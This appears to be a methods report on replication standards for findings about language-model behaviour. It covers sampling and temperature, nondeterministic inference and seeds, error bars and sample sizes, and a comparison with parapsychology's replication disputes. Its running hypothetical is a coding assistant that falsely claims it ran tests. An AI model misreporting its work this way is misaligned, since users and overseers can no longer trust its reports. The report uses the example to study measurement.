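# Replication standards for findings about sampled language model behaviour

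## Sampled outputs, and why parapsychology is a useful comparison

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, and a second, much simpler program usually picks one at random. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents built on language models mostly work this way, so asking the same model the same question twice can produce two different answers. Often the answers differ only in wording, but sometimes one discloses a mistake that the other hides.

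Researchers study language model behaviour much as psychologists study people, and they publish findings such as "this model deceives its user". Each finding rests on a sample of outputs, and another team with a fresh sample may not see the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about what evidence a finding needs before anyone should believe it. Some want runs that anyone can repeat word for word. Others want enough runs to measure how often the behaviour occurs, or a plan published before the researchers looked at the outputs. Some think a single well-documented case is enough if the claim is modest. Researchers in parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, have been arguing about very similar questions for ninety years.

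### From a prompt to a sampled reply

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. The model takes all the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

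p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i, K is the vocabulary size, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets.

Suppose a coding assistant has fixed a bug without running the tests, and the user asks whether it ran them. Suppose also that only three tokens can start the reply: "No" with a logit of 2, "Yes" with a logit of 1, and "Sorry" with a logit of 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.107, gives the probabilities. The other columns show the same calculation after dividing the logits by 0.5 and by 0.1.

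| First token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.99995 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.00005 |
| Sorry | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.000000002 |

The false answer, "Yes", comes up about one time in four at T = 1 and about one time in 22,000 at T = 0.1, though the model is the same. The odds of "No" against "Yes" are exp(1/T), so halving the temperature squares the odds. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers this setting usually picks the most probable token every time. In this example the false "Yes" would then never appear, but it would appear in every run if it had the highest logit. The rate of false answers is therefore defined only for a stated temperature.

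The three probabilities fit end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "No" covers 0 to 0.665, "Yes" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "Sorry" covers the rest. A random-number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the token whose range contains that number is selected. A draw of 0.70 therefore gives "Yes" at T = 1, but the same draw gives "No" at T = 0.5.

The random number generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of one model produce the same text if they run on matching software with the same prompt and seed. At each step, the text so far is the same, so the token probabilities are the same, and the same draw picks the same token. Randomly sampled output is therefore repeatable in principle. This sampling seed is different from a training seed, which fixes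 the randomness of training and produces another model when changed.

Each chosen token joins the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different twenty-token continuations. A behaviour is therefore almost always a very large set of texts, such as every reply that a reader would count as a false report about the tests, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The set is too large to list, so researchers sample some replies and have a rule, a person or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) sort them. When the model drives an agent, different tokens can also lead to different actions. In a customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation, and everything the agent does afterwards starts from a different result.

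### Four types of claim

Suppose the same coding assistant, when told to fix a bug and run the tests, sometimes writes that the tests passed when it never ran them. People can make four different claims about this behaviour.

An existence claim is that the assistant did something at least once under stated conditions, such as claiming to have run tests when it had not. One authentic transcript is enough to prove this, even if the assistant reports honestly in a thousand later runs. To refute it, a critic would have to show that somebody tampered with the log or that the tests did run.

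A rate claim is a claim about how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a team makes 200 runs with one fixed prompt at T = 1 and finds 12 false reports, or 6%. New runs can contradict this figure, but they can also appear to contradict it by chance. If the true rate is 6%, a second team that makes only 20 runs has a 29% chance of seeing no false reports. If it sees none, it may well announce that a true finding failed to replicate.

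Next, a new version of the assistant gives 6 false reports in 200 runs, and the developer says that the rate of false reports has halved. This is a comparison claim, which says that a rate differs between two models, prompts or conditions, and now both samples carry noise. Two samples of 200 runs from one unchanged model with a rate of 4.5% would differ by six or more reports nearly one time in five.

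A general claim covers cases that nobody has tested. It might be that a particular coding assistant misreports its work whatever the project and however the user words the request, or that coding assistants in general do. Running the same prompt ten thousand more times adds almost no support for such a claim, which needs tests on other prompts, models and versions. A headline such as "AI assistants lie about their tests" makes the general claim, even when the only evidence for it is one transcript.

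### Card guessing and its critics

Parapsychologists study psi, their name for telepathy, precognition (sensing the future) and the influence of mind on matter. *Experimental Parapsychology*, an overview in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, traces the experiments from nineteenth-century observation of mediums to J. B. Rhine's laboratory at Duke University. Rhine and his students had people guess cards there in the early 1930s, and his book *Extra-Sensory Perception* (1934) made the work famous. The deck had 25 cards, five each of a circle, a cross, wavy lines, a square and a star. A person who guesses blindly gets five right on average.

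The Duke researchers claimed that people could name cards correctly more often than chance predicts. In one series from 1931, Charles Stuart, then a student, recorded 147 hits in 495 guesses at geometric figures, where chance predicts 99. That is 7.4 hits per 25 cards instead of 5. The result is more than five standard deviations above chance, so luck is a poor explanation for the series taken by itself, and the dispute was about what else could have produced it.

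Rhine had closed the book with an appendix of suggestions for people who wanted to repeat the experiments, and people did. At Princeton in 1936, W. S. Cox ran 25,064 trials with 132 people and found no sign of psi. Cox attributed the disagreement either to uncontrolled factors in the procedure or to a difference in the subjects, and nobody could easily tell which. Other critics found that some of the cards were legible from the back and that guessers could pick up cues from the experimenter's face. Rhine had already guarded against a few such leaks in some tests, by putting a screen in front of the cards and running a motor to drown out any whispering. In 1940 Rhine and several colleagues published a book-length reply, but the critics found flaws in its best experiments too.

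The dispute went on in this way for decades, through the ganzfeld experiments on telepathy under mild sensory deprivation and the psychologist Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on precognition. Neither side persuaded the other, but the methods improved. *Registered reports* (Wiseman and colleagues, 2019) describes one improvement. In the mid-1970s Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, worried that his field was leaving its negative results unpublished, and co-founded a journal that preferred to accept papers on their design, before the data existed. Mainstream psychology adopted the practice in 2013. In *Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two*, Stuart Ritchie, who writes about flaws in research, presents a recent study of psychic powers as a model for all of science.

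### A control group for science

In a short essay, *Parapsychology: the control group for science* (2009), Allan Crossman argued that science needs a control group, and he credited most of the argument to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A drug trial gives one group a dummy pill because some patients recover anyway. The equivalent for science would be a community that runs experiments, applies the usual statistics and publishes in journals, but studies something that does not exist. Its positive results would show how many "discoveries" ordinary methods produce when there is nothing to find. Crossman thought that parapsychology is that community. Because parapsychologists do get positive results, he concluded that other scientists should tighten their procedures until parapsychologists using the same procedures would rarely get any.

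Scott Alexander took the idea further in Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014). Larger samples, stricter significance thresholds and searches for unpublished studies guard against mistaking noise for a signal. They don't help when an experiment produces a real signal for the wrong reason. If guessers can identify the cards from their backs, more trials only make the surplus of correct guesses more certain. Similarly, if a prompt hints at the answer the researchers hope for, more samples only measure the effect of the hint more precisely.

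Proponents reject the premise that psi does not exist, because that is the question being tested, and they blame received opinion and journal policies for keeping the evidence from other scientists. Even some doubters who commented under Crossman's essay thought it too hasty; one recalled that many of Newton's contemporaries dismissed gravity as magic because it acted at a distance. Official reviewers have been less willing than Crossman to decide the matter in advance. The National Academies' *Enhancing Human Performance*, a review for American government sponsors, held that psi claims must be judged on controlled and potentially replicable data. Research continues, and the University of Virginia's *Scientists mine 70 years of research in search of answers about ESP* describes a review that called any conclusion about brain activity linked to psi premature and asked for larger samples and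 better replications.

A second problem, whether or not psi is real, is that parapsychologists may not resemble the scientists they stand in for as a control group. Another commenter on Crossman's essay pointed out that parapsychologists have to prove that their subject exists, while biologists don't have to prove that life does, and the two jobs may well attract different people. Alcock, a critic of the field, wrote in an editorial that its members range from careful experimenters to people who consider science inadequate for the paranormal.

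These objections mainly weaken attempts to estimate a false-positive rate from parapsychology's journals, which assume that psi is unreal and that parapsychologists are typical researchers. Studying how cues leaked, or why two laboratories got different results from one protocol, requires neither assumption.

### How far the comparison carries over to language models

A few authors have come close to this comparison. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, takes lessons from psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many published effects did not hold up. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) looks to human psychology and to comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, where researchers once argued about whether apes had learned language. In Mind Matters' *The Large Language Model (LLM) “Superpower” Illusion Dies Hard* (2025),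 the economist Gary Smith compares people's eagerness to believe in the abilities of language models with Rhine's work on psi. Smith recounts how Rhine counted an unusual number of misses as evidence for psi, and checked whether wrong guesses matched the next card or the one after. But Smith is criticising belief in the models' abilities rather than standards of replication, and later models have made that criticism out of date.

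One study belongs to both fields. Boyle (2025), in *Testing Noetic Potential in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT guess which of five cards on a website hid a picture. It scored 32 hits in 100 trials, where chance predicts 20, with a p-value of .005 (the probability of a result at least that extreme by luck alone). The site draws the target after the guess. If its draws are independent and truly random, every guesser averages 20%, including one that always says "three". The extra hits could therefore come from luck, from the site's undisclosed random-number generator or from the experimenter, who relayed each guess by hand. Boyle names all of these possibilities, but filed no plan in advance. Very little follows from one session with one model.

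None of these works applies lessons from parapsychology's record to the standards that findings about language models must meet. That comparison is this report's own, and it has limits.

The comparison with parapsychology holds where the two fields work under similar conditions. Both count hits in a random series, and many of the effects are small relative to the noise. In both, the people counting often care about the result. A parapsychologist has a subject to defend, a safety researcher may hope to expose a danger, and a developer may hope to show that a fault in the last version is gone.

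The comparison with parapsychology fails first on subject matter. A sceptic can doubt that psi exists, but language models plainly have behaviours. Nobody doubts, for example, that they output false statements, and the argument is about how often, under what conditions and why. A surprising report about a model therefore deserves less initial scepticism than a surprising report about telepathy.

Sampling a model is also fast and cheap. Cox needed 132 people for 25,064 trials, while Vaccaro says another run with a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Small samples are therefore much harder to excuse. But Vaccaro stresses that the low cost also lets researchers try one prompt after another until they get a finding, and readers will see only the last prompt.

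Language models can also be copied. Cox could not rule out that Princeton's subjects simply differed from Duke's. Two laboratories using the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that define a model, have the same subject, so a difference in subjects cannot explain conflicting results. They can even build a better control group than Crossman's by drawing two samples from one unchanged model and running the whole comparison on them. The true difference is zero by construction, so the control does not require agreement that psi does not exist. This works best with models whose weights are public. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes some findings about closed commercial systems as essentially anecdotes, because outside groups cannot access the systems to repeat the work.

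Finally, researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes on the way to a false report, change some of them, and see whether the false report goes away. Parapsychologists have looked for traces of psi in brain activity, but they have no agreed mechanism to look for and cannot rerun the same guess in the same brain with one thing changed.

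## The case for exact repeatability: seeds, temperature zero and deterministic inference

Researchers can often repeat a language model experiment exactly, because the same weights, prompt, settings and sampling seed should give the same transcript. Nobody could do this with the Duke card experiments, so when critics suspected a leak in one of them, they couldn't rerun that series to find out. People who put exact repeatability first want researchers to use this advantage, because they think nobody can check a result that can't be rerun.

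The argument is strongest for existence claims. Suppose a team publishes a transcript of a coding assistant claiming to have run tests that it never ran, and the developer suspects that someone edited the log. If the run is repeatable, the developer can regenerate the transcript instead of trusting the team. The team can also delete one sentence of the prompt, run it again with the same seed, and know that any difference in the output came from the deletion. Neither check works if outputs vary between identical runs.

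Defenders of this view add that most of the remaining randomness is an engineering fault. Horace He traced and fixed this fault in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), where "inference" means running a trained model. He says engineers accept unexplained numerical differences because their systems are "probabilistic" anyway, and he calls this defeatism.

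### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt often gives different text at temperature zero, even though always choosing the most probable token should give the same text each time.

The trouble starts with rounding, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 rounds to 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms at every step, so its logits depend slightly on the order of addition.

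He found that the unpredictable timing of GPU cores mostly doesn't explain why language model outputs vary, although many engineers blame it. The GPU, the chip that does this work, runs many cores at once, and if they finish in an unpredictable order, the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. But generating text usually involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave results that matched to the last bit.

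The order of addition can change with the batch size. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up whole rows of numbers by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the small program that performs one operation on the GPU) may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only their own request.

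Most of these rounding differences don't visibly change the output, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words, and their texts diverged from that point.

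A seed has no effect at temperature zero, because nothing is drawn at random. At higher temperatures it fixes the random draws, but the probabilities can still change. In the earlier example, "No" covered the range from 0 to 0.665, so a draw of 0.70 gave the false "Yes". If rounding raised the top of that range to 0.71, the same seed and draw would give "No".

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, with several models on four types of chip, and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. Nearly all the large movements were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula. If two tokens compete and the gap between their logits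 shifts by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 only becomes 0.991. The probabilities therefore barely change when a model is nearly certain of the next token, but a reply of several thousand tokens usually includes some steps where the top candidates are close.

### Repairing the arithmetic

Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The completions included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

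The lab then swapped in batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores happen to be free. The replacement cuts pieces of 256, with a remainder of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence that the changing order of addition caused the earlier variation, though it comes from one prompt and one model.

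Deterministic inference is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds, a slowdown of 61.5%, after the lab improved one kernel. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, its widely used program for running models. The workloads differed, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. In 50 trials of one test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs and its deterministic mode produced one.

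On shared servers, a single request for deterministic output also forces its whole batch onto slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The paper proposes using fast kernels and verifying their output afterwards. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to repeatable shapes, so that most of the fast kernels can still be used. The slowdown hardly matters for a study of a few thousand short transcripts, but it matters a great deal to a company serving millions of users, so researchers who study a commercial service will usually find that it doesn't offer deterministic inference.

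### Other laboratories have other machines

Batch invariance makes a run repeatable on one set-up. A second laboratory may use different chips, or split the model across four chips instead of two, and either change can alter the order of addition again.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect at temperature zero. They ran four models on mathematics and programming tests under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). They also varied the numerical precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

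The worst case was a small reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers, tested on 30 competition problems. Temperature zero removed the deliberate randomness, but differences in hardware introduced about as much in BF16. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, or nearly three problems, while the percentage of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. In FP32 the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was zero.

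A benchmark score can be nearly repeatable even when hardly any of the transcripts behind it are. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, because many small differences average out. Yet over 90% of the problems produced diverging answers in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

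The evidence that numerical precision affects results is weaker for averages over many sampled runs. When Yuan and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 16 runs per configuration on the 30 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across configurations. They attribute most of this to limited precision, but sampling error alone can reach 2.3 points with 480 answers (16 runs on 30 problems). With 64 runs, the spread was larger in FP32 than in BF16. They recommend sampling repeatedly and reporting error bars if the budget allows, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

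### What software and companies offer now

Researchers who run their own models can switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open programs for doing so. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta, but lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and dozens of models that have passed its tests. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode. Both modes cover sampling above temperature zero as well as greedy decoding.

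These modes don't always do what they are named for. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic only if every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state gives bit-for-bit identical logits. They compared logits after changing the batch, splitting the prompt into different chunks, processing a reply in one pass instead of token by token, and reusing stored calculations.

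On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's mode passed all 784 with one kernel, but with the other it passed only 3 of the 384 comparisons between single-pass and token-by-token calculations. On the smaller Gemma 3, which vLLM does not list as tested, both modes failed some comparisons in every category. Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, with machine-checked proofs of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

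A mismatch in the last bit of a logit often leaves the text unchanged, so these failures overstate the problem for someone who only wants the same transcript. They still show that a researcher should test repeatability on the model and kernels in use. Even a perfect score on one hardware setup wouldn't guarantee repeatability on another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes repeatability across different numbers of GPUs as an open problem that batch-invariant kernels don't solve.

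Commercial services don't promise exact repeatability. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers "mostly deterministic" outputs and a fingerprint that changes when the company alters the model's weights or the infrastructure. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeatability with a fixed seed as best effort.

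Outsiders have less control over some newer models than they had over older ones. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores the temperature setting and two related settings that exclude unlikely tokens, and it plans to reject requests containing them in future generations. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic dropped the same settings with Claude Opus 4.7 and, in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, with Claude Sonnet 5. An outside team therefore can't set the temperature to zero on these models. If a finding had to be exactly repeatable to be believed, almost no outside finding about them would qualify, however many runs the team had made.

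### The objection that one output hides the rest

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Thinking Machines Lab in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over texts, and that an evaluation that uses one fixed output per prompt ignores nearly all of that distribution. Their main worry is safety, because a dangerous reply with a low probability may never appear at temperature zero. A model can then pass the test and still give that reply when users sample from it. The coding assistant that occasionally gives a false "Yes" is an example.

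Their experiment on reworded test questions gives this argument less support than they suggest. They paraphrased or otherwise altered the questions in four language-understanding tasks and measured how much of its original accuracy each of 17 models kept. Claude kept 79% to 82% with one output at temperature zero, and 85% to 91% when it sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7 and the majority answer was used. But the majority vote may account for the gain. It is also a poor way to find rare failures, since an error that appears in one answer out of ten is almost never the majority answer.

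The safety argument follows from what temperature zero does, so it doesn't need that experiment. But it is an argument against relying on one output, which repeatability doesn't require. SGLang returns different replies for different seeds and the same reply whenever a seed recurs. It uses the seed to compute a noise value for each token, adds that value to the token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is still chosen with its softmax probability. A team can therefore draw 200 replies with 200 seeds, count the false reports, and let anyone regenerate all 200.

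SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the user supplies another. A researcher who switches it on and sends the same prompt 200 times will get the same reply each time, and could mistake the resulting rate of 0% or 100% for a reliable estimate of how often the model produces the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues separate three kinds of stability that people tend to treat as one. Bitwise determinism means every rerun gives identical output. Distributional reproducibility means repeated sampling gives the same frequencies, though individual replies differ. Semantic stability means the meaning or the task outcome stays the same while the wording changes.

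Bitwise determinism is the right standard for resolving a disputed transcript, finding a bug or checking whether a software update changed anything, and Joshi and colleagues accept it for these purposes. Claims about rates and comparisons need distributional reproducibility instead. If one team finds false reports in 6% of its runs and a second team finds about 6% in fresh runs, the second team has replicated the result even if no two transcripts match.

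Semantic stability is closest to what users care about, but measuring it requires deciding which differences in wording matter. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are interchangeable in a short biography but not in an answer about boroughs. Any kind of stability is also compatible with bad behaviour, such as an assistant lying about its tests in every run.

### What to archive, and what a seed secures

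A seed controls only some of what can change between runs of a software agent. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it can't keep a web page or database unchanged, or stop a request from timing out. They recommend freezing or recording whatever the agent received from outside: retrieved documents, stored memory, the list of available tools and the result of each tool call. Someone who repeats the run can then feed the recorded results back to the agent instead of querying the live web.

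The archive should also contain the request that reached the model, which may differ from the one the researcher wrote. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in Agno's software for building agents. When a user set the temperature to 0, the program treated the zero as a missing value and dropped it, so Claude ran at a default near 1. A researcher who wrote the methods section from their code would have unknowingly reported the wrong temperature.

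Along with the request, a paper should report the seed for each run, the exact model version, the version and mode of the inference software, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. Most importantly, it should include all the raw outputs. Anyone can rescore saved outputs and recompute the published numbers, even after the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. This is often the only way to reproduce findings about commercial systems. Rescoring can reveal a scoring rule that counted honest reports as false, but not a forged transcript, which regenerating the run could reveal.

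Archiving a seed lets other laboratories reproduce a run if their software implements seeding reliably, but it gives no evidence that another seed would produce the same result. Suppose an assistant makes a false report in one run out of 1,000. A team that tries 3,000 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one such run. If the team publishes that seed, every laboratory with the right set-up will see the false report every time, which establishes as firmly as possible that the assistant can make one. A laboratory that picks its own seed will still have a 99.9% chance of seeing an honest report.

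## The case for measuring distributions: sample sizes and error bars

People who want to measure distributions treat a finding such as "false reports in 6% of runs" as a claim about the rate, not about any one transcript. They want every paper to report an estimate, its margin of error and the number of runs used to calculate them.

Error bars give "failed to replicate" a definite meaning. The team that found 12 false reports in 200 runs measured a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. The method that produces such an interval captures the true value in 95% of samples. If another team finds 9 in 200, or 4.5%, the two results are consistent, because they differ by 1.5 percentage points and chance alone often produces differences of 2 points between samples of this size. The team that saw no false reports in only 20 runs hasn't contradicted either result, because its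 interval extends up to 16%.

Most recent work on this starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, complained that researchers treated evaluations, the sets of test questions that developers use to measure models, as contests for the highest number rather than as experiments. This habit matters even on large tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, each 1.3 points or less, were too small to distinguish from chance. Chandrahas had only the overall percentages, and answers to individual questions might have separated more of the models.

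### How many runs a comparison needs

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a rate p measured in n independent runs, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With a rate of 6% and 200 runs, that is 1.7 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Before comparing two rates, a researcher chooses how often to risk each of two mistakes. The usual choice allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. The second figure is the power of the study. To meet both targets, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 so that 80% of samples get past it. Solving for the number of runs in each condition gives

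n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 (before rounding). For rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.0025 gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 432, so the comparison needs about 430 independent runs of each version.

The developer who announced that false reports had halved, from 6% to 3%, had 200 runs of each version. Reliably detecting a real halving from 6% would take about 750 runs of each, and 200 would detect it only about 30% of the time. Detecting changes in rarer behaviours takes far more runs. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that researchers often report rates of misaligned answers below 1%, and that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

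The same arithmetic applies to telepathy experiments. Suppose a person tries to identify which of four pictures somebody else is looking at. Chance gives 25% hits, and if the true rate is 32%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 310 sessions. The design fixes the chance rate, so the researcher has to estimate only one rate. Comparing two groups of people with unknown rates would take about 650 sessions in each group.

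A laboratory that runs 50 sessions will miss a true rate of 32% at least three times out of four. We should therefore expect repeated failed replications from laboratories with samples this small, whether or not the effect is real.

### Many answers to few questions

The formula above assumes independent runs, and runs of the same prompt aren't independent evidence about how a model behaves on other prompts. Miller handles this by splitting the variance, the square of the standard error, into two parts. Write the score on question i as

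s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average score on that question over endless repeats, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. If a team draws n questions at random and asks each one K times, the variance of the overall score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the average score differs from question to question. E(σ²) is the variance of repeated answers to one question, averaged over the questions. Asking more questions reduces the error from both, but repeating the same questions reduces only the error from E(σ²).

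In Miller's worked example, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions, Var(x), is 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, E(σ²), is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

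Studies of model behaviour often use a few carefully written prompts and many samples of each. To see what this costs, let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, Var(x) / [Var(x) + E(σ²)]. It equals the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Putting ρ into Miller's formula shows that nK answers carry as much information as

nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With 20 prompts, 50 samples of each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 64. A million samples of each prompt would raise this only to 67. By contrast, 1,000 different prompts with one sample each would be worth the full 1,000. A researcher who treats the 1,000 correlated answers as independent will report a standard error about four times too small.

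The penalty depends on the claim. If the claim covers only those 20 prompts, the differences between them aren't sampling error, and all 1,000 runs count. Wang (2025) makes the same point in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with the driving theory test. If the examiners publish the questions in advance, nobody needs to worry about which other questions might have come up. But the claim "this assistant misreports its work" also covers prompts that the researchers never tried.

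Questions can also come in groups. A reading test may have sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong together. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists already used. For every pair of questions in the same group, the researcher multiplies the two deviations from the average score, then sums the products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If a model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

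Miller tried this on three published tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. DROP therefore gives about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

ρ varies even more than these ratios suggest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test whose problems come from templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with 10 templates, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74 between problems from the same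 template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A team can't always estimate the correlation ρ from its own data. When all 40 programming tasks in a sample came from one repository, intervals from resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot. A pilot on 15 questions predicted that using 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor on other questions was 3.52. That prediction accounted for the limited supply of templates. The simple design effect, which does not, gave only 2.77.

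### Comparing versions on the same prompts

For a comparison claim, a team can remove much of the variation between questions by giving both models the same ones. Models usually fail on many of the same questions. If the team subtracts one model's score from the other's question by question, most of the variation in difficulty cancels. The variance of the difference is

Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

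and the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together, is usually positive. In an example of Miller's with a correlation of 0.5 and no luck in the answers, pairing cuts the variance by a third. It costs nothing, because the team has already collected the data.

Pairing works best when each model also answers each question several times. Wang calls the variation between questions data noise and the random variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, and measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, typical pairs of models needed the following gaps to reach significance.

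| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing two models' results by question reduces the noise from question difficulty, and averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers, but neither does both. Wang found that after pairing, prediction noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the questions, so repeated sampling helps more when comparing models than when estimating one model's score.

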